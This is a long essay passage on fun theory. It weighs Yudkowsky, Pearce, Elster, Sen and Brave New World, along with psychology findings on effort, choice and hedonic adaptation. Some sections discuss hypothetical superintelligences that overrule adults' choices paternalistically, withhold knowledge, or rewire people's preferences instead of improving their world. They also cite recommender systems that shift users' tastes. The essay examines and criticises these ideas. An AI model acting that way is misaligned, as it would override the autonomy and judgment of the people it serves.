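Yudkowsky wants each person's life to keep getting better, partly because people get used to what they have. He has calculated how much matter this could require. If the fun a mind can have grows with the cube of its size, and life must improve by 2% a year, the mind needs ten times as much matter about every 350 years. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so even a mind that started with a single atom would run out of atoms after about 28,000 years. He also calculated, less seriously, that if someone's best orgasm improved by 10% a year, the brain chemicals involved would collapse into a black hole in under 1,200 years.

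This result assumes that people need a percentage improvement each year. If a fixed amount were enough, their minds would need to grow only linearly, and they might live until the universe ended. Yudkowsky doesn't know which kind of improvement people need. Human senses generally notice proportional differences (a candle is obvious in a dark room and invisible in sunlight), which suggests a percentage. But that is how our brains work now, and he is willing to change them if he has to.

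Yudkowsky also thinks that people should look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they will be. He compares a computer game that displays every future ability at the start with one that lets players discover them, and says he would have a stronger will to live in the second kind of world. Several game designers told him he was wrong about games, because players have to make choices they can't undo and hiding the consequences leads to regret. He replied that designers could offer many routes to success, so that a surprise wouldn't punish anybody for choosing badly.

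On the discussion page for *Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*, a reader asked whether people don't get a lot of their enjoyment from planning holidays. Some evidence supports this. Jeroen Nawijn and colleagues surveyed 1,530 Dutch adults in 2010 and found that people with a holiday coming up were happier than those without one, while most were no happier than anyone else after they got back. Yudkowsky's rule allows anticipation, since people would know that something good was coming, but knowing the details may be part of the pleasure.

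A life could have challenge, novelty and surprise and still consist of one excellent video game after another. Yudkowsky has cried over video games, but he says they have never moved him as much as significantly helping one real person. When a game ends, nothing in it affects the player's life any further. He thinks strong emotions evolved to respond to events with large consequences, such as falling in love or escaping a tiger, so people living through disconnected episodes will feel only weak emotions.

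Readers offered counterexamples. One remembered lying on the floor for several minutes at age twelve after a racing game went wrong. Others noted that online games keep running when a player logs off, and that friends remember what happened. The point about online games fits Yudkowsky's view quite well, because shared games have consequences.

Removing danger would therefore leave many human emotions with nothing to respond to. Yudkowsky suggests that our descendants will eventually need new ones. He warns against attaching joy to whatever is easy or frequent, which would lead back to pleasure for its own sake. He argues that people should first work out what kind of life makes sense, and then attach feelings to its main events in proportion to their long-term importance. His favourite candidate for such an event is creating a child.

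### Pain in proportion

In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky considers whether life needs suffering as well as consequences. The argument for suffering is that stories need conflict and pain, so a world without them would contain no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.

He accepts only part of this, since a life that is dull to read about can be pleasant to live. Tragedies may also seem greater than happy stories because people can feel pain more intensely than pleasure. In experiments, losing something hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gaining it pleases. The gap is much bigger at the extremes, since an untrained person can cause more pain in seconds than anyone can cause pleasure in hours. Yudkowsky has never heard that people born unable to feel pain find ordinary pleasures inadequate. They do have to keep checking themselves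 for cuts and burns, so pain is useful, but something less horrible might serve the same purpose.

He proposes keeping some pain, such as broken legs and broken hearts, but removing the kind that destroys people, so there would be "no broken people". Penalties would also fit mistakes. You might blister your hand on a hot stove, but you wouldn't spend the rest of your life in a wheelchair because you looked away for two seconds. People would be stronger and less exhausted, so the remaining pain would frighten them less.

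David Pearce would remove all suffering, and Yudkowsky thinks he is probably right that it could be done. Yudkowsky prefers to keep some because he worries that deleting large parts of human nature would leave a much simpler creature. But he admits that he may just be afraid of a very different world. A child who grew up without cancer or slavery wouldn't think the world had already changed enough, and might see heartbreak as the next thing to cure. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether that child would be wrong. Keeping some suffering is the least secure of his conditions, because people seek out challenge and novelty, while the case for heartbreak rests mainly on caution.

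### Do people actually want difficulty?

Psychologists have mostly treated effort as something people try to avoid. Wouter Kool and colleagues (2010) had volunteers choose repeatedly between two decks of cards, one of which made them switch between mental tasks more often. Over time, the volunteers tended to choose the easier deck. Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld (2024) combined 170 studies, in which 4,670 people in 29 countries did 358 tasks. The more mental effort a task took, the more unpleasant people found it, although the link was weaker in Asia than in Europe and North America.

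Yet people pay to climb mountains and run marathons. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola reviewed this puzzle in *The Effort Paradox* (2018) and concluded that people tend to avoid effort but also value it. They value things more when they have worked for them, and sometimes they value the work itself. A well-known example is the "IKEA effect", which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely demonstrated in 2012. Fifty-two people either assembled a plain storage box or inspected one that was already built. The builders bid an average of 78 cents to keep theirs, and the others bid 48 cents. In further experiments, the effect vanished when people took apart what they had made, and those who had to stop before finishing bid much less. So effort seems to add value mainly when it succeeds and leaves something behind, which fits Yudkowsky's demand for real victories and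 lasting consequences.

Research on flow supports him more directly. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word for complete absorption in a task that stretches one's abilities. In a 1989 study, he and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to 78 working adults, who for a week recorded what they were doing and how they felt whenever the pager went off. People had better experiences when both the challenge and their skill were above their own average. According to Csikszentmihalyi's book *Flow* (1990), both were above average in 54% of the moments when people were working and only 18% of those at leisure. But they were more motivated during leisure than at work. A fun theorist could read this as a mistake about what they enjoy, or as a sign that they disliked having a boss. We can't tell which from this study, because nobody assigned the participants to hard or easy activities. A later meta-analysis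 of 28 studies by Carlton Fong, Diana Zaleski and Jennifer Leach (2015) found only a moderate link between flow and a balance of challenge and skill.

Newer experiments do control the difficulty. In 2025, Aidan Campbell, Inzlicht and a colleague reported six studies with nearly 2,900 participants, some of whom did harder or easier versions of a task while others only imagined doing so. More effort generally made the task seem more meaningful. This is compatible with the finding that effort feels bad at the time, because meaning is different from enjoyment. It also fits Yudkowsky's argument better than a finding about pleasure would, because he relies on what people approve of on reflection.

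The most awkward result for him comes from Georgia Clay and colleagues (2022). They rewarded some of 121 volunteers for how hard they worked on a memory task, as measured by heart activity. Everyone then chose the difficulty of a set of maths problems, knowing there was no more money to earn. Those who had been rewarded for effort chose harder problems, and five online experiments with 1,457 people gave similar results overall. So people can learn to like effort, which suggests that they can also fail to learn it. Every adult in these studies grew up in a world that rewards hard work at least some of the time. Children raised in a paradise where trying hard never made any difference might not want challenge at all, and a designer who asked them would conclude that they didn't need it.

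## Fun theory on running your own life

A well-meaning helper could make effort pointless. If a superintelligence stepped in whenever somebody was about to fail, people would still make plans and work hard, but this would no longer affect how their lives turned out. So Yudkowsky also asks what a powerful helper should leave alone.

### Better rules instead of personal help

Yudkowsky's model in *Free to Optimize* (2009) is the law. Many courts have to follow earlier decisions, even when today's judges think they could do better. He used to think this was reverence for the past, which made no sense to him because engineers don't treat old designs as binding. He changed his mind when he learned that the usual reason is predictability. People can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how the courts will treat them.

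He thinks a superintelligence could help in a similar way, by giving people a world that runs on better rules and then not meddling. The rules would stay the same and apply to everyone. People would pray to a being that made exceptions, but they don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because they know gravity always works the same way. They learn how it works and use it for their own purposes.

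The alternative is help fitted to each person. A human helper foresees so little that the other person still has plenty to decide, but a superintelligence might leave them nothing to decide. Imagine an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, hands you $250 and leaves. You seem to have done almost everything yourself, but you would have ended up with $1,000,000 whatever you did. If the AI had predicted that you would earn $400,000, it would have given you $600,000, and if it had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million.

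A second AI might simply give you $1,000,000. You then earn your $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750. This AI gave you 4,000 times as much money as the first, but it interfered less with your life, because every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer.

But the second AI might have chosen its gift because it wanted you to finish with exactly $1,999,750. In that case it was steering you, even though it did nothing differently. Yudkowsky accepts that people may care about how a helper reaches its decisions as well as what it does. One reader suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. If your total would have risen and fallen with your effort, you were in control.

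The same test applies to decisions that aren't about money. Someone whose guardian AI has picked her town, her job and the stranger she sits next to on the train has less left to plan. Her choices did not shape her life if the AI would have steered her back to the same one whatever she chose.

Merely expecting help can also weaken people. Yudkowsky mentions children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, some of whom never become capable adults because they never need to. A superintelligence could pretend that it wouldn't rescue people and then rescue them anyway. He rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

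A reader doubted that better rules could stay simple. A rule against hurting people, for example, needs something that can tell an assault from a boxing match, so people might end up living under an alien mind after all. Yudkowsky answered that a rule can be complicated and still be predictable. People can guess what a judge will decide because they think much like judges, but they couldn't guess the decisions of something far smarter. He would also want a constitution to require that one person be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

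In the Mars story, the AI gave nobody a script, but it chose the starting conditions because it could predict what people would do under them. A superintelligence that wrote a world's rules the same way would still be steering people. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore works only if the designer chooses rules for their general effects, not to get particular results from particular people. A superintelligence could hardly avoid foreseeing some of those results, and he doesn't say how far the designer may take them into account.

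### Strength, tools and answers

Yudkowsky argued in *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) that stable rules are useful only to people who can work out how to use them. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while people today depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. This specialization keeps modern civilization going, but a society with plenty to spare could let people learn much more for themselves. Writers tend to imagine future people with more and more buttons that do less and less comprehensible things, but Yudkowsky would rather those people became more capable than we are.

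One reader asked who would want to make their own tools when they could buy perfect ones and get on with what they enjoy. Another pointed out that men, women, children and slaves in early societies already divided the work. Both objections count more against a world where everybody has to be self-sufficient than against one where people have the time and teaching to understand what they use. Someone who lived a thousand years, for example, could spend ten years on each of a hundred trades.

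Giving people an answer can also deprive them of the pleasure of finding it. In *Joy in Discovery* (2008), Yudkowsky considers three explanations for why making a discovery feels so much better than reading about one. The first is that someone who has worked on a problem for months understands the solution in a way that a reader can't, because it answers all the questions she has collected. The second is that people overvalue what they have worked or paid for, as when they prefer the same wine from a more expensive bottle. The third is status, the pleasure of finding the answer before anyone else.

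Yudkowsky thinks status can't be the whole explanation for the joy of discovery. If it were, each truth could delight only one person, and Newton would have left much less to enjoy in physics. In a large enough universe, someone has probably already solved any problem you can solve, so a joy that depended on being first would be impossible. He concludes that something is a mystery to you if you don't know the answer, even if someone else does.

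A commenter replied that a neighbour who knows the answer can tell you, but an alien can't. Another commenter had stopped enjoying adventure games because he no longer struggles with a puzzle for weeks. He now looks up the solution as soon as he gets frustrated, and loses the pleasure of solving it. So having the answer within reach often spoils a discovery, even though other people's knowledge alone need not.

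### A group small enough to matter in

People also want some say in the rules they live under. *Dunbar's Function* (2008) is named after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that primates with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, live in larger groups. The relationship accounted for 76% of the variation in group size among 36 sets of related species, and extending it to human brains gave a group size of 148.

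Yudkowsky thought the exact figure of 150 was more or less bogus. Hunter-gatherer bands usually had 30 to 50 members, and teams in *World of Warcraft* were most closely knit at about 50. Dunbar and a colleague later found that historical farming communities of about 50, 150 and 500 people were unusually common and lasted longer than others. But when Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation from brain size in 2021, their estimates had ranges as wide as 4 to 520 people. The argument depends only on the safer claim that companies and countries are far too big for their members to know one another.

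In a small band, someone who disliked a rule could argue with the person who made it, or leave with a few friends. An employee of a large company may never find out who made a rule, and equipment costs and existing contracts make it hard to start again elsewhere. The news also leads people to compare themselves with the richest and most beautiful people on Earth, and few can be the best at anything others care about. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which Harvard students preferred earning $50,000 while their peers earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while their peers earned $200,000.

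Migration seems to be evidence against him, since people keep moving to rich countries where they will rank lower. But a Canadian reader knew immigrants who earned more than before and were still despondent for a while about their lost standing. They may have thought the move worth it overall, so migration shows that people will trade standing for other things, not that standing is unimportant. Large societies also contain smaller ones. Another reader observed that star academics tend to think the whole world consists of other high-achieving academics, though that group is still far larger than a band.

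This part of fun theory is in tension with the demand for stable rules. If a superintelligence has settled all the rules permanently, people have nothing left to argue over with their chief. Some rules would have to be open to local change, perhaps by letting people choose among whole societies. Yudkowsky himself hopes minds will grow until they can keep track of enough relationships for everyone to belong to a single community.

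### Shortcuts that do harm when refused

More options should never hurt a perfectly rational agent, because it can ignore the ones it knows are worse. Real agents must spend effort comparing options. Yudkowsky points out in *Harmful Options* (2008) that anybody could write an unbeatable chess program in one line if the only legal move were the winning one. A reader added that an agent may not know which options are worse, so someone who opens a door at random is worse off with two tigers behind the doors than with one.

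Yudkowsky's more interesting claim is that an option can do harm even if a person understands it and turns it down. Suppose that a computer game has a button that wins the current level and hands over everything the player would have gained there. (His own version is a corridor past all the enemies, always visible out of the corner of the player's eye.) A player who resolves never to press the button still has a different game:

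- Without the button, she reaches the next level only if she fights well. With it, she can reach the next level however badly she fights, so her skill no longer decides whether she gets there. The AI that topped up earnings to a million dollars did much the same to work.
- Every difficult fight now includes the question of whether to go on fighting. She has to answer it again each time she loses.

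The button doesn't change the fact that she won by fighting. If she wants to win that way, her skill matters as much as before, just as people happily climb mountains that have a railway to the top. The harm the button does therefore depends on how much of the fun comes from needing to win and how much from winning in a particular way.

Players report different experiences with games that offer an easier option. One found *Skyrim* more satisfying overall on a high difficulty setting, but felt tempted to lower it after every hard battle. Another said that the easy route undermined *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, an otherwise well-designed game where ventilation shafts lead around almost every obstacle. A designer could solve part of the problem by letting players lock the difficulty at the start.

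### Evidence on too much choice

Yudkowsky also relies on the psychologist Barry Schwartz, who argued that having more to choose from can make people less happy, since someone who picks one dessert out of fourteen gives up the other thirteen. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. Shoppers passed a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. Of those who stopped at the large display, 3% bought a jar, compared with 30% at the small one.

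Later work did not support this as a general rule. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in total. On average, larger selections made people's choices or satisfaction worse by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing (psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect). But the results varied widely, and some experiments found that more choice helped.

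Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) tried to explain the variation, using 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that large selections do cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people don't know what they like, or they want to get the choice over with. Elena Reutskaja and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 7,000 people in six countries, and in most of those countries too little choice was a more common complaint than too much.

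Yudkowsky's dessert example therefore doesn't hold in general, though it may for an undecided diner with a confusing menu. He also recalled an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests, and concluded that resisting temptation uses up mental energy. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested that idea in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an effect size of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

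None of this is much evidence about the button. Adding a twenty-fourth jam doesn't make the other jams too easy to get, so experiments with jam can't show whether a shortcut spoils a challenge. The evidence that it does is still mostly testimony from people who play games.

### Temptation and difficult locks

In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, vastly intelligent machines will do almost anything a citizen asks, including rewriting his mind. The law forbids no peaceful act, so a citizen may destroy his own judgment in a moment of anger, and nobody may then restore it against his will. Yudkowsky thinks this is the great flaw in an otherwise splendid utopia, because its citizens must avoid even a single lapse.

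Long lives make this much worse. Suppose the chance of giving in on any one day is one in a million, and that giving in is permanent. The chance of getting through *n* days is then (1 − 0.000001)^*n*, which is about 69% after a thousand years and under 3% after ten thousand. Almost everybody would eventually give in, including people with far more self-control than anyone alive.

Yudkowsky calls such gifts devil's offers and distinguishes them from dangers that people reach through their own ability. *31 Laws of Fun* proposes that "dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks". People could still learn to alter their own brains, but no machine would do it for them and no shop would sell the kit. They would have to do their own engineering to gain a moderately dangerous power, and the science as well to gain a very dangerous one. He hopes that anyone clever enough to gain such a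 power will also be wise enough to be careful. He compares this to space travel, which people can achieve if they study hard, but which would be much more dangerous if a six-year-old could manage it with string and cardboard.

Readers doubted that the lock tests the right thing, because being able to rebuild a power from scratch is weak evidence that someone will use it well. It is also easier to learn how to change a brain than to repair a bad change. One defender thought Yudkowsky had deliberately chosen a weak test as a compromise between safety and freedom.

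Others preferred safeguards that people choose. Wright's citizens can sign a contract that lets someone restrain them by force if they turn to addictive drugs or harmful changes to their minds, so one sensible decision could protect them from later weakness. Another reader suggested copying the way computers restore the old screen settings unless the user confirms the new ones within a few seconds. These safeguards need less secrecy than Yudkowsky's locks and address most of his worry about single lapses. But the contract does not help people who never sign it, or who cancel it before they give in.

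### Is withholding help paternalism?

Yudkowsky went further than keeping dangerous tools off the market, suggesting that a world's designer might be justified in banning standard textbooks in certain fields so that people had to make the discoveries themselves. One reader said he would cry, and another found it "deeply creepy" to hear such things from a man who planned to build an AI that would run the world. The objection is that hiding answers for people's own good treats adults like children, and that someone may be suffering from a problem the hidden answer would solve.

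Yudkowsky agrees that adults are very rarely justified in taking choices away from other adults who haven't agreed to trust them, but he thinks a superintelligence might be more like a parent, with much better knowledge and no human appetite for power. He used to tell people that it would respect all their decisions, but later decided that he had believed this because it was easy to sell. He compares people who want to make every decision themselves to a friend who drives across the country because he's afraid of flying, although flying is safer.

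That comparison shows that having control can make people less safe, but it doesn't show who should decide how much control to give up. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why anyone should bother to work out which offers a good superintelligence would make if the answer to every disagreement was that the superintelligence knew better. Yudkowsky believes people can't always tell when to trust themselves, and that applies equally to the people who design the superintelligence.

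He also says nobody calls gravity a tyrant for keeping them on the ground. But gravity doesn't decide anything, while a superintelligence that could cure an illness and keeps quiet has made a choice and shares responsibility for what happens. The analogy works better for rules the superintelligence's makers set up openly, with people's agreement, than for secrets it keeps from those people.

He has a stronger answer to the point about suffering. A cure for cancer is worth having no matter who finds it, so helpers should hold back only where the value lies in doing the thing oneself. The textbook ban therefore makes sense, if at all, only in a world whose rules have already removed serious illness and poverty, where the harm from an unanswered question is frustrated curiosity and lost time. Even there, a designer could give the answers to anyone who asked, without announcing them. This would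 protect most of the joy of discovery without keeping anyone ignorant, though people would still be tempted to look.

The answer is weakest where the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous. Someone who understood how the brain produces pleasure might be able to cure depression, but she might also be able to wirehead herself. Making this knowledge harder to unlock means depressed people wait longer for treatment, while making it easier means more people wirehead themselves. A helper could give out the treatment and keep the theory secret, but then patients would depend on a tool they don't understand and couldn't make.

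## The case for changing people instead of the world

Yudkowsky would make knowledge of how the brain produces pleasure hard to get, but David Pearce would make it the main tool for building paradise. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) argues that we should use genetic engineering and better drugs to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel, and that improving the world around people will never make them happy for long.

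He blames hedonic adaptation, or the "hedonic treadmill," which he traces to feedback mechanisms in the brain. He expects virtual reality to demonstrate this. One day it will let everyone live out any fantasy at almost no cost, he predicts, but most people will soon be bored and anxious again because their brains will be the same. If he is right, an AI that moved Stephen Grass to a perfect planet without changing his brain would do him little lasting good.

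### Raising the whole scale

The crudest way to change people is wireheading. Rats with an electrode in the brain's reward system will press a lever to stimulate it for days instead of eating, sleeping or having sex. Pearce thinks humans could legitimately choose something similar, but he treats it as one of many options and recommends a different one.

Pearce's proposal keeps the ups and downs of mood but raises them all. Suppose a burnt hand scores −8 and dinner with friends scores 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. Adding 20 to everything makes the burn 12 and the dinner 26. They are still 14 points apart, so people would have a reason to take their hands off the stove. Pearce calls these differences "gradients of bliss". The current abstract of the manifesto, BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, describes the final aim as a world in which "no experience falls below hedonic zero".

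Pearce rejects the complaint that permanently happy people would sit and smile while their houses burned down. He expects them to be more ambitious than we are. If a friend had a terrible accident, he argues, she would be less blissful and you would work furiously to help her recover. He also compares emotional pain to physical pain, which people used to defend. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* cites Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics who thought labour pains "most desirable". The comparison is fair up to a point, but an anaesthetic doesn't change what a patient cares about, and a permanent change of mood might.

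Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, already lives a little like this. Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) reported that at 66 she felt almost no pain because of a rare mutation, and that she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had worked and raised a family, but she often burned herself without noticing and had memory lapses. So a cheerful life without much pain is possible, but nobody has yet built Pearce's substitute for pain, a warning that feels good.

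His evidence from rats with electrodes in their brains is weaker. He thinks it shows that happiness itself never grows dull. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported on a woman who could stimulate an electrode that doctors had implanted in her brain to treat chronic pain. It gave her erotic sensations, and at her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back. Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, who study pleasure in the brain, argued in 2015 that many such electrodes may have produced wanting more than liking. If so, the rats are evidence that craving can go on indefinitely, which doesn't establish that happiness can.

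Pearce would start by strengthening the brain's dopamine system, though he warns that dopamine is not simply a pleasure chemical. Doctors already give people with Parkinson's disease drugs that imitate dopamine. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating in 17.1% of those taking such drugs and 6.9% of those not taking them. This suggests that increasing people's motivation can give them urges they would not have chosen.

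### Do variety and independence matter only because brains reward them?

A more radical version of Pearce's position extends the hedonist's point about boredom to everything that fun theory requires. If people value variety and independence only because evolution built brains that reward them, anyone who could rebuild the reward system could make a blank wall produce the same feeling. Fun theory would then be a description of how one species' brains work, and a designer who supplied endless new challenges would be working harder than necessary to produce a feeling that is available directly.

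Pearce supports the first step with déjà vu, in which a new place feels familiar, and its rarer opposite, jamais vu, in which a familiar place feels new. The feeling of novelty can therefore occur without actual novelty, and vice versa. He says that every second could, in principle, be as thrilling as having witnessed the Creation. An engineer could presumably also make people feel that they run their own lives, whether or not they do.

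But someone who has déjà vu has made a mistake, and people who want to learn new things don't generally want to be mistaken about whether they are learning. Evolution also gave us pleasure, so if coming from evolution makes the love of variety dispensable, it should make the love of pleasure dispensable too. Pearce would reply that pleasure is different, because he thinks value simply is a kind of experience. That is hedonism, which the argument has to assume because facts about the brain can't establish it.

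The premise also weakens Pearce's case against wireheading. He concedes that a utilitarian may not care whether our descendants become wireheads or "superminds". His main ethical reason for keeping them alert is that there may be suffering on other planets, and rescue missions would need competent crews. That reason would no longer apply once the missions were finished.

### Searching for a world and a mind together

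Let *S*(*w*, *m*) be how satisfied a mind *m* is with a world *w*, from 0 to 100, and let *m*₀ be a mind like yours today. An AI could keep the mind fixed at *m*₀ and look for the world with the highest *S*(*w*, *m*₀), or it could vary both the world and the mind and look for the pair with the highest *S*(*w*, *m*).

The joint search can never end with a lower score than the first search, because it includes every pair available in the first. It usually ends with a higher one, because most minds are not *m*₀ and some are very easy to please. Suppose your kind of mind reaches 90 in a rich world that uses 1,000 units of energy per person, while another kind reaches 100 in an empty room that needs one unit. The AI should choose the second kind even if it has to make only one person happy. If its goal is the largest total, it can use the same 1,000 units to run a thousand such minds, which score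 100,000 in total. Since a mind that scores 100 everywhere also scores 100 in a bad world, the AI has no reason to build a good one.

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke finds the same problem in the view that morality consists in satisfying as many preferences as possible. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, you can satisfy her by giving her an apple or by making her want the banana. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates strong new ones for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann will long for it to be even. Everyone connected to the machine is perfectly satisfied, though nothing outside their heads has changed.

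A preference not to be altered wouldn't protect Ann, because the machine could remove that preference first and then remove the others without frustrating it. It would protect her only if the AI gave special weight to the preferences she has now. Zinke suggests a rule of that sort, under which one satisfies people's actual preferences where possible and changes them only where it isn't. She doubts that anyone can justify the rule without appealing to something like autonomy, which a theory that counts only satisfaction leaves out.

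The instruction "Make a future I will not regret" fails in the same way. The AI could build something splendid or remove your ability to feel regret, and if it asked you afterwards, you would report no regret in either case. Pearce presents losing that ability as an attraction, saying that someone who opts for permanent bliss also opts for "a lifetime's freedom from second thoughts".

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve points out that judging a change by the preferences it produces ignores a person's present interest in shaping who she becomes, while judging it by her present preferences ignores how she will see her own interests later. For example, a seven-year-old who had the final say might never agree to become an adult who prefers conversation to trampolines.

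### *Brave New World*

Huxley's novel is the classic picture of a society that has carried out the joint search. Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, tells John "the Savage", who grew up on a reservation outside the system, that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". The state grows embryos in bottles and sorts them into castes, from the clever Alphas to the stunted Epsilons. It then uses conditioning and messages repeated during sleep to make each caste love its work. Mond says that doing dull work all day is no sacrifice for an Epsilon. Soma, a drug without a hangover, relieves whatever unhappiness remains.

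Mond cites two experiments in support. The Controllers once gave Cyprus to 22,000 Alphas to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the menial jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. The Controllers also tried a four-hour working day in Ireland, which led only to unrest and more soma use. So Mond suppresses labour-saving inventions, he says for the workers' sake. This is a poor argument by his own standards, since a state that can condition people to love operating lifts can presumably condition them to love more free time. He fits people to their jobs because he wants stability, and he keeps them happy to maintain it.

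In Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mond and the Savage argue about what is lost when people are changed to suit their world. Mond offers substitutes, such as soma, which gives patience without moral effort, and a compulsory monthly treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate, which produces the physical effects of fear and rage. The Savage says he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom and sin. Mond tells him he is claiming "the right to be unhappy", and adds the rights to have cancer, to starve and to live in constant fear. After a long silence, the Savage claims them all.

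In *Brave New World*, the Savage shouldn't have had to accept typhoid to be free. Mond ties the two together, but nothing in the story forces a designer to do that. In a later foreword, Huxley wrote that the book's most serious defect was giving the Savage only two options, an insane utopia and a primitive life that is hardly less strange. A world with both antibiotics and Shakespeare is an obvious third option. The Savage's better point is that the citizens cannot want what they have lost. When he asks why they can't see *Othello*, Mond answers that they wouldn't understand it.

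Pearce says that Brave New World gives happiness a bad name. Soma tranquillises people, whereas the states he has in mind are energetic, and he cites animals that rise in rank, or refuse to be subordinate at all, on drugs like Prozac. He thinks people would be harder to rule if everyone were in high spirits. That may be true of the happiness Pearce would choose, but a government that could choose its citizens' moods would have good reason to prefer the tranquillising kind.

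### Adaptive preferences

People's preferences can also adapt to the world without anyone engineering the change. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster explored this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfaction counts, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox's preference changes without his awareness. He also distinguished it from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and now prefers the city, won't change her mind just because a cottage becomes available, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

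The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have been poor or dominated all their lives learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a survey of satisfaction may rank them as fairly well off. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said that they were ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5% of widows, although widows were a notably deprived group. The figures don't show whether the widows felt well or had only stopped complaining. Either way, an official who relied on them would have given widowers priority for medical care.

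In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, described badly undernourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise, and then they began to demand water and electricity. The programme changed the women's views before it changed their conditions, so *S* presumably fell at first, and an AI trying to maximise *S* would have cancelled the programme.

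Sen and Nussbaum therefore ask what people are able to do and be, as well as how content they are. That test separates proposals that are easy to lump together. The wirehead fails it, and so does the Epsilon, who has been made incapable of almost everything. Pearce's tireless achievers might pass, because they could do all that we can and more.

Adjustment isn't always bad. Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so a kind parent will encourage her to take up painting, or perhaps punk music. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adjusting one's values and standards can be good or bad, depending on the details. If a preference is adaptive, that is a reason to look at how it arose, but it doesn't prove the preference is mistaken.

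### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky's call for new emotions shows that he wants minds to change. But in *31 Laws of Fun* he advises designers to ask what they can achieve through the environment before they alter anyone's mind, and then to prefer small alterations to big ones. In terms of the formula, they should search over *w* first and keep *m* close to *m*₀.

Yudkowsky's *Changing Emotions* (2009) explains why changing people is hard, using the example of a man who would like to try being a woman for a week. If only his body changes, he has to relearn how to move and would lose any skill at judo. If his whole brain becomes that of a typical woman overnight, Yudkowsky thinks the man has died and someone else has woken up. A gradual change avoids this, but every intermediate brain has to work, and evolution has tested only the male and female ones. The man's memories were formed by circuits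 that no longer exist, so he would need a new kind of brain that could work as either male or female. Even if the change succeeded, the resulting person might not want to change back.

Transgender readers disagreed about the example. One, a few years into transition, had needed to learn to run again, and agreed that altering a body is far easier than altering a mind. Another thought he had exaggerated how much of gender is wired into the brain, and compared her own change to a change of religion. If she is right, the change needs much less rewiring than he supposed. His wider point, that a change described in three words may leave billions of decisions for somebody to make, doesn't depend on who is right.

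One critic's reply, *My $0.02 (or 1 utilon, if you prefer)*, argues that nobody can avoid being changed. Adolescence, strokes, falling in love and even reading a book all change who we are. Schools exist partly to give children new wants. Brent Roberts and colleagues (2017) combined 207 studies of therapy and similar treatments and found moderate changes in personality, mostly towards emotional stability, after an average of 24 weeks. Medicine can also act on a desire directly, and few people would call reducing a craving for alcohol an attack on who the patient is. When Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol problems either a low weekly dose of the weight-loss drug semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks, the drug reduced craving.

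The boundary between world and mind is also less firm than the rule implies. The AI on Mars could influence what Stephen wanted by choosing *w* alone. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) showed, with simulated users, that recommender systems, the software that picks what people see online, have an incentive to do this. When trained for long-term engagement, they benefit from shifting people's tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply.

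Changing the environment before changing people is a sensible order of work but a weak safeguard. The best argument for it is that people can object to a bad world, but often can't object to a bad change in their own minds because it alters the judgment they would need to recognise the problem. Pearce similarly says there would be "no going back" from his own programme because nobody would want to. He sees this as a recommendation, while Yudkowsky sees it as a warning. But people would refuse to go back whether the change was wonderful or a well-made trap, so we can't use their refusal to tell which it was.

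### What would make a change legitimate?

Yudkowsky ended his essay by asking what distinguishes good emotional changes from bad ones, and did not answer. Four criteria come up repeatedly, and each works badly in some cases.

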